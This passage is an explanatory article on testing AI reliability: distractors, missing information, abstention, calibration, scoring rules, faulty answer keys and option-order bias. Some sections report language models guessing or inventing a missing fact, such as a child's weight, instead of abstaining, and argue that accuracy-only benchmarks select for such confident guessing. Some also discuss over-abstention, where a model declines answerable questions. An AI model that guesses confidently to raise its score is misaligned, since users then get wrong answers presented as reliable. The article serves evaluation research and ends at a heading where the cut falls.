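# Testing AI reliability with noise, missing information and the option to abstain

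## What a fixed benchmark measures and what reliability means

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers and outside evaluators test many models on the same set and compare the scores. Most of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to reply to written prompts. A typical benchmark uses clean questions, meaning that each one has an answer and includes all the information needed to find it. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

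Users' questions are less tidy than benchmark questions. They leave out facts, include irrelevant details, and may list only wrong possibilities. Some researchers therefore add noise to benchmark questions or remove information from them, and let the model decline to answer. Much of this work uses medical questions, where a confident wrong answer could hurt a patient.

### Items, grading and accuracy

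An item is one benchmark question together with any background text, answer options and instructions. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options, and the plausible but wrong ones are called distractors. The model writes a letter, or a few paragraphs that end in a letter, and a script finds the letter and compares it with the answer key. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 models on three sets of medical questions, used regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to find the letter, and they failed on fewer than one response in 100,000.

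Short-answer items have no list of options, which makes them harder to grade. "300 mg", "0.3 g" and "three hundred milligrams" are the same dose, but a script that looks for "300" accepts only the first. When a right answer can be worded in many ways, evaluators often have another language model grade the responses, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge also makes mistakes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to check the judge against human grading on a representative sample.

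Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things this percentage can measure. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well the model does on these particular items. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which the items are a sample, which is estimated with more uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

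Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference papers on benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. For example, if a model scores 90% on medical licensing-exam questions, evaluators still need separate evidence that it would be good at advising patients.

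Those two claims differ partly because the usual format rests on several assumptions. Guo and colleagues name two of them, that the correct answer is among the options and that the item supplies the information needed to reach it. The format also assumes that there is exactly one right answer, that everything in the item is relevant, and that the model must answer. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) examined four of the best-known benchmarks and found that none gives any credit for declining, so guessing can only help a model's score.

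If the aim is to find out whether a model knows something, it makes sense to hold all other conditions constant. But the resulting score can mislead readers who treat it as a forecast of how the model will behave when those conditions vary.

### One item in five versions

A small dosing problem shows what happens when evaluators remove the assumptions one at a time. They call each controlled change a perturbation and compare results before and after it.

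| Version | Question | Options | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A child weighs 20 kg. The dose of a medicine is 15 mg per kg of body weight. How much should the child get? | 30 mg, 300 mg, 660 mg | 300 mg |
| More distractors | The same | 30 mg, 35 mg, 300 mg, 660 mg, 3,000 mg | 300 mg |
| Irrelevant sentence | The same, plus "The child is 112 cm tall." | 30 mg, 300 mg, 660 mg | 300 mg |
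| Right option removed | The same as the unchanged version | 30 mg, 660 mg, none of the above | None of the above |
| Weight removed | The dose of a medicine is 15 mg per kg of body weight. How much should a child get? | 30 mg, 300 mg, 660 mg | Decline, because the dose depends on the weight |

The distractors match particular errors. Adding 15 and 20 gives 35, using the child's weight in pounds (about 44) gives 660, and misplacing the decimal point gives 30 or 3,000. Neither the longer list nor the child's height changes the arithmetic, so a model that can solve the unchanged item should also solve these two versions.

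In the last two rows, unlike the others, the right response itself changes, but for different reasons. In the answer-absent item (the one without the 300 mg option), a competent model can work out the dose, determine that it isn't listed, and confidently answer "None of the above." In the information-absent item (the one without the weight), no model can work out the dose, however competent it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar real-life question, in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without saying what the dog weighs.

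Multiple choice makes the missing weight more likely to mislead a model. The three options correspond to children of 2, 20 and 44 kg. Since 20 kg is an ordinary weight for a child, a model can work backwards from the list and choose 300 mg, which would match the original answer key. If the grading script accepts only one of the three listed doses, the decision space (the set of responses open to the model) contains no right response to the last version.

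### Abstention and its neighbours

Abstention means declining to commit to an answer because knowledge or evidence is insufficient. An abstaining model would reply to the question without the weight that there isn't enough information to work out the dose. Three other replies look similar, and test results depend a good deal on how graders classify them.

A clarifying question, such as "How much does the child weigh?", is probably the most useful reply in a live conversation. A partial answer would give the dose as 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg for a 20 kg child, which is everything the evidence supports. A safety refusal, such as "I can't advise on medicines for children", would be due to a policy about the topic rather than the missing weight.

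The unchanged item helps show why a model declines an incomplete question, which the incomplete question can't show on its own. A model that declines even when the weight is given is reacting to the subject, while one that declines only when the weight is left out is responding to the missing information.

Published definitions of abstention differ. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals based on safety or policy, but count caveats and partial answers. The grading prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a request for clarification as abstention. NAAIMES uses the word "refusal" only for cases caused by safeguards, and Ravikumar wants to exclude safety refusals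 and partial answers from the abstention score. So two studies can report different abstention rates for identical behaviour. It is safest for testers to record the four kinds of reply separately and state which ones they included in the total.

When a model may decline to answer, accuracy should be reported alongside other measures. Coverage is the share of items the model chooses to answer. Selective accuracy, which Wen and colleagues call "reliable accuracy", is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a model faces 100 items, answers 80 and gets 72 right. Its coverage is 80%, its selective accuracy is 90%, and its plain accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure, is 72%. Declining an item it could have answered is called over-abstention. This needs to be measured because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would handle every unanswerable item perfectly.

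Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a model reporting 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough to decide when a model should decline to answer. A model that is right 72% of the time and reports 72% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the items it will get wrong. The paper therefore separately measures discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

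### Three properties that go by the name of reliability

Engineers define reliability, roughly, as performing as required without failure for a given time under given conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this definition from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which took it from an international standard. The definition suits a pump, but for a language model it leaves open what is required and under which conditions. People who call a model reliable may mean that it stays right when the wording changes, that it is right every time, or that it abstains when it should.

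Robustness usually means staying correct under harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues, who study agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools), measure it by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. Because this ratio compares totals, it doesn't show when some items change from right to wrong and an equal number change from wrong to right.

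*Measured or Real?* (2026) examines results on individual questions, not just total scores. It tested 15 models on the 2,365 school science questions of the ARC-Easy benchmark under 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The study estimated how well a single configuration shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, and even the models with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, scored no higher. Some models with good accuracy were still unstable across prompts.

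A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so answering a question correctly once doesn't mean it will do so every time. Much of this variation is deliberate randomness, which evaluators can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. But NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, because a model that always fails is perfectly consistent.

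Measuring whether an agent is right every time therefore requires a stricter count. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, reports both the share of tasks an agent passes in at least one of three runs and the share it passes in all three. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each task on each independent run, the first figure would be 99.9% and the second 72.9%.

A steady overall score is weak evidence that a model answers individual questions consistently. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times over a full set of project-management questions. The largest standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.583 percentage points, but the study warns against confusing low variability with correctness. Over a long test, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right also largely cancel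 out, so the total can stay steady while individual answers change. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but their results on each question were more consistent for the tables. Princeton University argues that this difference matters in practice because users can identify and work around tasks that a model always fails, but can't do so when the failures change from run to run.

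Ordinary benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether a model declines when no answer is warranted, because every question on the benchmark has an answer. Across 20 models, mostly from 2024, Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models abstained better on maths problems with missing context, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since their training. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model, scored over 90% on exam questions with a single distractor. On difficult published cases with three distractors and no correct option, it chose "none of the above" only about half the time. The question sets differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the high exam score didn't indicate how the model would do when no option was correct.

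Real systems do seem to gain these properties at different speeds. Among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, while smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. That result rests on two agent benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest, so it may not carry over to question answering. (They also track how much harm failures do, which matters most for agents that can delete files or spend money.)

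The dosing item alone shows that a model can have one of these properties without the others. In a hypothetical test, three models each receive three of the item's versions, five times per version.

| Model | Unchanged | With the child's height | With the weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right 4 times | Right 4 times | Answers "300 mg" 5 times |
| B | Right 5 times | Wrong 5 times | Answers "300 mg" 5 times |
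| C | Right 4 times | Right once | Declines 5 times |

Model A is robust because the extra sentence doesn't affect its accuracy, but it is wrong one time in five and makes up a weight when none is given. Model B gets the original question right on every run but fails on every run when one irrelevant fact is added. Only Model C detects that the weight is missing, but its arithmetic is too unreliable to depend on. If these rates are typical of the three models, a benchmark that used the original question once would, more often than not, mark all three correct.

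## What existing benchmarks leave out

A tester can learn a lot about a benchmark before running any model on it. The scoring rule shows what score "I don't know" would get, and the paper that introduced the benchmark shows which assumptions of the usual format its designers dropped, if any. Reading some of the items that strong models get wrong also helps, because the mistake is sometimes in the answer key.

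### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model guesses at random on a multiple-choice item with *m* options, exactly one of them right. It earns 1/*m* points on average, or a quarter of a point with four options, while abstaining always earns 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and on average it scores higher.

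The gains from guessing add up over a whole test. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 four-option questions. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60%. The second guesses on all 40, gets about 10 right by luck and scores about 70%, with about 30 wrong answers. It would fail to outscore the first model only if all 40 guesses were wrong, which would happen about once in 100,000 tests. If it had enough partial knowledge to rule out two wrong options on each of the 40 questions, guessing would add about 20 points instead of 10.

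*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extends the argument to questions without a list of options. If there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one of them is right, a model can't consistently give all of them a probability of zero. At least one answer therefore has some chance of being right, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always earns 0. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, has a higher expected score than abstaining on this kind of test.

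The proof assumes that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that the right answer is never an abstention. Test designers can change either condition by deducting points for errors or by including questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" or "I don't know". Some exams for people already penalise errors or, equivalently, give some credit for a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* article, lists India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and past versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples.

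Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, algorithms and models to release, and so end up selecting for guessing as well as knowledge. That is plausible, but harder to establish than the arithmetic. The article's experimental evidence is indirect. A simple method made four leading models decline to answer when two of their own answers disagreed. This reduced their errors but also their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

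A quick way to check a scoring rule is to calculate the scores of two hypothetical models, one that always guesses and one that always declines to answer. On MMLU, a widely used set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the guessing model would get 25% and the declining model 0%. Penalizing errors can instead favor declining. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, deducts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) calculated in *AA-Omniscience* that a model declining all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth out of 36.

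It is safer to mix questions a model should answer with questions it should decline, and to report the two results separately. *Know2Guess* (2026) does this. For example, it reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained every time it should have, but also declined 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size, got 41% of the answerable questions right and abstained on only 11% of those it should have declined.

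### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards and the ten benchmarks behind them. Nine of the ten use binary grading, which marks a response (or each part of it) as either right or wrong, and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, in which models must fix problems in real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields.

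The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, an honest "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while the grading instructions allow 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors. Ravikumar examined four other benchmarks, including MMLU and the school maths problems of GSM8K. Together, the two reviews cover 14 benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for declining.

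That is a small sample, and the result depends on which leaderboards are included. HELM, the project behind one of the four, also has a safety leaderboard that includes BBQ, a benchmark where "I don't know" is often the right answer. In one BBQ item, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The survey also covers leaderboards only as they were in June 2025, and some developers have since changed what they report. Kalai and colleagues themselves point to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

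Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model could score perfectly on that measure by answering all 2,500 questions wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not answered, but developers often use accuracy as the headline figure.

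| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher, but it also gave 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions, or about 12 extra errors for every extra right answer. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. Few people looking up a fact would think that, and a reader who saw only the two accuracy figures wouldn't know about the extra errors.

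### Which features earlier benchmarks had

Several earlier benchmarks have the features used in CLEAR, a study of medical questions by Guo and colleagues. This contradicts part of their justification for the study, which is that existing methods cannot capture how models deal with noise, ambiguity and uncertainty in the set of possible answers.

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test from 2018, includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and the right response to these is to say so. BBQ, from 2022, also includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. In 2024, Wen and colleagues surveyed measures of abstention, including one that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

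Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, added the options "I don't know" and "None of the above" to 50,000 multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The resulting benchmark is now known as LLM-Uncertainty-Bench. Two of the datasets had only two options per question, so the researchers added two more, taken at random from other questions. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. They used half of the questions to set a cut-off such that the options passing it should include the right answer at least 90% of the time. They then applied the cut-off to the other half and counted how many options passed, with more options indicating a less certain model. Some of the more accurate models were less certain by this measure.

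The closest precedent is Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions that Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues compiled in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024). They replaced the right option with a plausible wrong one in half of the questions, and in those cases gave credit for choosing "I Don't Know/None of the above". Guo and colleagues cite a medical precedent, a 2025 study that replaced right answers in MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, with "None of the other answers" and found that performance fell by up to 38%.

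The table compares 13 benchmarks. A feature counts only if the designers included it on purpose. A MedQA question may describe a patient in more detail than the answer requires, but this doesn't count because nobody added the detail to see whether it would mislead a model. "Abstain action" means that the benchmark scores declining to answer as a separate kind of response, and "stated penalty" means that the prompt includes the penalty for a wrong answer.

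| Benchmark | Added distractors | Irrelevant context | Answer-absent items | Information-absent items | Abstain action | Credit for abstaining | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| GSM8K | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| MedQA | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| WildBench | No | No | No | No | No | Partial | No |
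| SimpleQA | No | No | No | No | Yes | Not in accuracy | No |
| SQuAD 2.0 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BBQ | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM-Uncertainty-Bench | In two of five datasets | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Abstain-QA | Only to replace the right option | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In words only |
| AbstentionBench | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AA-Omniscience | No | No | No | No | Yes | 0, against −1 for an error | In words only |
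| CLEAR | Number varied | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every feature of CLEAR in the table had appeared in an earlier benchmark, but each of those benchmarks lacked something. SQuAD 2.0 has no answer options and AbstentionBench doesn't vary the list of options, so neither can show whether a longer list makes abstaining harder. BBQ covers only social bias. In LLM-Uncertainty-Bench the right answer is always among the options, so a model can only lose by choosing "I don't know". Abstain-QA combines "I don't know" and "None of the above" into one option, so a model that rejects every answer looks the same as one that can't determine the answer. It also uses each question either with its right option or without it, never both, so nobody can compare a model's responses to the two versions.

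CLEAR uses the same questions with and without the right option, and with different numbers of distractors. It also tests "None of the above" and "I don't know" separately, so researchers can see how the changes interact. For instance, Guo and colleagues report that abstention falls faster than accuracy as distractors accumulate, which none of the earlier benchmarks in the table could have shown.

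The claim about existing methods is therefore too broad, though a narrower claim about this combination of features would be fair. Guo and colleagues partly concede this by acknowledging medical benchmarks that physicians have validated, but they object that the approach doesn't scale. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns cost, not whether the methods exist. CLEAR criticises benchmarks for assuming that the necessary information is present, but it never removes information from a question or adds irrelevant text. Its distractors all come from the original items, so even the longest version of a CLEAR item has no more wrong options than the original exam question.

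The column for irrelevant context is empty because researchers have mostly studied it in separate datasets, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence to maths word problems. The last column has no numbers. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for an error, but its prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Abstain-QA used much stronger language. In its most extreme prompt, the user claims to face prison and a fine if the model makes mistakes. On questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, this raised the share of answer-absent items on which GPT-4 Turbo abstained from 33% to 62%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable items from 48% to 38%. Without a stated rule for how heavily errors count, there is no way to tell whether the model was then too cautious or not cautious enough.

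### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

Even a well-designed scoring rule depends on an accurate answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions, and in 57% of those on virology.

Such errors hurt a careful model more than a careless one. Suppose the key to the dosing question in the previous section wrongly listed 660 mg. A model that mistook pounds for kilograms would get the point, while one that correctly answered 300 mg, or noticed a problem and declined, would get no credit. Repeating the labeller's mistake earns credit because it matches the key, so Ravikumar understates the problem by writing that it scores the same as declining.

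Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. If two answers are defensible and the answer key lists only one, a model that picks between them at random earns half a point on average, while one that asks which meaning the user intended earns nothing. Other questions are unanswerable by accident. One high-school maths question in MMLU refers to a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but omits the equations. A guess among its four options still has a 25% chance of earning a point, while the best possible reply, that the equations are missing, earns nothing.

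Items that every model fails are a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench*, a page that lists results for 25 models item by item, includes a dialogue in which someone asks what else Stanley Kubrick directed. One option is that he also directed *The Shining* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is true and answers the question. Another, presumably added at random, is about Roger Federer. None of the 25 models received credit for this item. A faulty answer key is much more likely than all of them missing the obvious reply.

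Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to remove such problems by making "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a perfect score is attainable. They started with 15 older benchmarks, sampling the larger ones. Many people regarded these benchmarks as solved and blamed the remaining errors on bad labels. The researchers gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

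They found that faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' errors on most of the benchmarks. They counted 27 faulty questions (9%) in their sample of 300 from GSM8K, although the text of the paper gives the figure as 5%. Faulty items caused about half of the errors on GSM8K and about three quarters of those on SVAMP, another set of maths word problems. In MMLU's high-school maths section, only two of 270 questions were faulty. Given the figure for virology, an error rate for MMLU as a whole is evidently a poor guide to any one subject.

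Cleaning the data also revealed real model errors. One question asks how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. When Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time. On a benchmark with many bad labels, researchers could easily have dismissed this error as noise. The models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are well out of date, but the procedure doesn't depend on any particular model.

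This method misses a faulty item if every model agrees with the wrong key, because nobody then checks it. The number of faulty items found is therefore a minimum. Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with another team's review of 100 MMLU questions, the two differed on one question, where an expert on the other team had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

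Tests of abstention need this kind of checking at least as much as ordinary benchmarks do, because it is easy to write a bad unanswerable question. A worker wrote one for SQuAD 2.0, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" in an answerable question. A model gets credit for declining to answer it, but this is little evidence that the model can tell when a passage lacks a fact.

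Deleting every defective question also seems somewhat wasteful, since some could be used to test abstention. The MMLU item with the missing equations would make a good information-absent item if its key were "not enough information". A tester who wants to measure both answering and abstaining could clean the answerable items as Vendrow and colleagues did, then move the clearly incomplete ones to a separate set in which declining is the right response. Merely confusing items would still have to be deleted, since reviewers may not agree on what a good reply would be.

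### The case for keeping plain accuracy

Accuracy is popular partly because it is easy to compute, especially for multiple choice, where a short script is enough. Counting abstentions separately takes more work when replies are free text, because someone has to decide which ones are abstentions. Jackson and colleagues use a language model to sort responses into four categories. They chose it after comparing four candidate models with human graders.

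Accuracy can also be measured without deciding how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise errors, but they accept that the right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Accuracy figures can be compared across laboratories and years if the items and prompts are the same, but penalised scores can't be compared if laboratories choose different penalties.

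For some tasks, a wrong attempt does almost no harm. If software automatically tests each proposed bug fix, or a proof checker verifies each proof, a failed attempt wastes only a little computing time, while declining gives up a chance of success. A model that tries everything is then more useful than one that sometimes declines, and accuracy correctly ranks it higher. This depends on the check being reliable, because a patch that passes weak tests and breaks something else causes harm.

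Accuracy can be a fair measure of knowledge if all the models guess when they are unsure. In the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. o4-mini had originally ranked higher because it was more willing to guess. Testers who want to keep accuracy as their main score can give every model the same instruction to guess and publish the share of questions each one still declined.

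## Adding wrong answer options

A tester can make a multiple-choice item harder by adding wrong options, or distractors, while keeping the question and the right answer the same. The model answers the same items with different numbers of distractors (*k*). For the dosing item, the options might be 300 mg (the right answer) and 660 mg at *k* = 1. The tester could then add 30 mg at *k* = 2, and 35 mg and 3,000 mg at *k* = 4. Because only the list of options changes, a consistent change in accuracy must come from the list.

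This works only if the items are the same at every *k*. If a two-option quiz is compared with a five-option exam, a difference in accuracy could come from the length of the list or the difficulty of the questions. It also helps to add options to an existing list instead of drawing a new one. If a model repeatedly switches from 300 mg to 3,000 mg when 3,000 mg is added, the tester knows which option caused the error.

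### Where distractors come from

The easiest source of wrong options is the original question. In CLEAR, Guo and colleagues drew distractors at random from each question's own wrong options. Exam writers had designed these to be tempting, but each question has only three or four, so CLEAR in effect measures how much easier exam questions become when some of the wrong options are removed.

Experts can write more distractors, but a wrong option may be recognisably wrong even without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four options from a Ukrainian exam for judges and hid the question. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", while a distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the law's wording. Ovcharov removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5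 answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts, which left 8,128 of 11,990. GPT-5.6 still chose the right option in 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the question, about twice the rate expected from guessing. After the distractors were rewritten, the score fell to 16.8%, which is so far below chance that the options must still contain a clue, now pointing away from the right answer.

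Language models can write wrong answer options, or distractors, in bulk. *D-GEN* (2025), which describes one such method, notes that earlier researchers used GPT to expand question sets from four options to ten. Machine-written distractors may not be a fair substitute for human ones. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different models resemble one another but generally don't resemble those written by people.

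The low-effort alternative is to borrow options from unrelated questions, like the option about Roger Federer in the Kubrick item. Nobody would choose it, so adding it lengthens the list without making the question harder.

### Checking that the distractors are wrong

A distractor has to be both tempting and wrong, and a test of how tempting it is can fail to detect that it is actually correct. *D-GEN* rates distractors by how uncertain they make a model, measured by how evenly the model spreads its probability across the options. A second correct answer would score very well on that measure.

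Such mistakes add up as the list grows. If each new distractor has a 2% chance of being defensible, adding six would leave about 11% of items with at least two good answers. Even a perfect model would lose several points of accuracy, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model handles longer lists poorly.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao et al., 2026) describes a strict procedure for adding wrong options to questions based on research papers. One language model proposes four to six options by changing a number, category, direction, place or other detail of the finding. A separate model checks each option against the paper and keeps it only if specific evidence in the paper contradicts it under the conditions stated in the question. It rejects options the paper doesn't address, because they might be true. The conditions matter because a statement that is false of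 one Arctic region in winter may be true of another in summer.

Human review is useful but not decisive. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts checked 150 machine-written questions about British public health guidance for faults such as a second, equally valid answer. They agreed on 81% of the questions, but much of that agreement could be chance, since most questions were probably fine. Their kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.39. A third expert helped settle the disagreements.

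Another useful check is to hide the question or its background, as Ovcharov did. *SciCustom* (2026) reports that a judge model given only the options and a simplified question scored 22%, close to guessing. That is reassuring, but Ovcharov's results suggest repeating the check whenever a stronger model becomes available.

### Order, length and labels

Some models favour certain positions in a list of answer options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It had to say what type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" as option A, it chose A. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, it still chose A. A benchmark that used only the original order would have marked it correct.

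Favoring one letter can make a model seem to know the answers. In Ovcharov's test with the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing. But it chose A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them.

This matters when the list grows, because a tester who always puts the right answer first and adds distractors below it will overstate the accuracy of a model that prefers A at every *k*. Shuffling the options removes this systematic advantage. A more thorough method is to put the right answer in each position in turn and average the results. If a model ignores what the options say and chooses position *j* with probability *q*<sub>*j*</sub>, its accuracy is *q*<sub>*j*</sub> when the right answer is there. These probabilities add up to 1, so with four options the average is 25%, however strongly the model prefers some positions. Any accuracy above that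 reflects the content of the options.

Ovcharov used this method on 400 items, again with the question hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the right answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, but it averaged about 36%, so its choices also depended on what the options contained. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged about 50%. Shuffling therefore corrects for position but not for wrong options that a model can recognise without seeing the question.

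The effect of option order in ordinary use depends on the model and its confidence in its answer. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) moved the right answers to different letters in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The accuracy of open models, mostly from 2024, varied by 4 to 13.5 percentage points. The larger of two Llama models led the smaller by one point or by twelve, depending on the letter. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did best on GPQA's hardest questions when the right answer always came first.

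Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test barely changed the accuracy of the newer models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six leading models, 0.5–6.2% of answers switched between right and wrong. For two small models, 25–30% did, but in roughly equal numbers each way, so their overall accuracy also barely changed.

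The models' accuracy helps explain why these results seem to conflict. The leading models got 93–99% of Ku's questions right, and a model that can identify the right answer doesn't have to default to a particular letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Sonnet 4.6's strong preference for the last option likewise appeared when it was given no question. Since extra distractors are meant to make a model less certain, a tester should shuffle the options even if their order had no apparent effect on easy questions.

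The length of an option can also affect whether a model picks it. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen options in MMLU without adding hints. A manual check of 100 examples found one whose meaning had changed. Lengthening the right option raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, from 60.3% to 89.0%, while lengthening one wrong option lowered it to 36.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed less, rising from 85.2% to 89.7% when the right option was longer and falling to 83.3% when a wrong one was. New wrong options should therefore be about as long as the right answer, or the test will partly measure a preference for long answers.

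Zhao and colleagues also turned each question into two statements, one true and one false, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, the same as with four options, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. A model can evidently choose the best of four answers without knowing whether each is true. The options' labels seem to matter less, at least in recent models. Ovcharov replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or digits for three models, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.7 points.

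It can be hard to tell whether a change of format has also changed the question. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposed trying each change first on questions that all the models under test answer correctly. If a strong model starts failing those, the change has probably altered the question too.

### CLEAR's design and results

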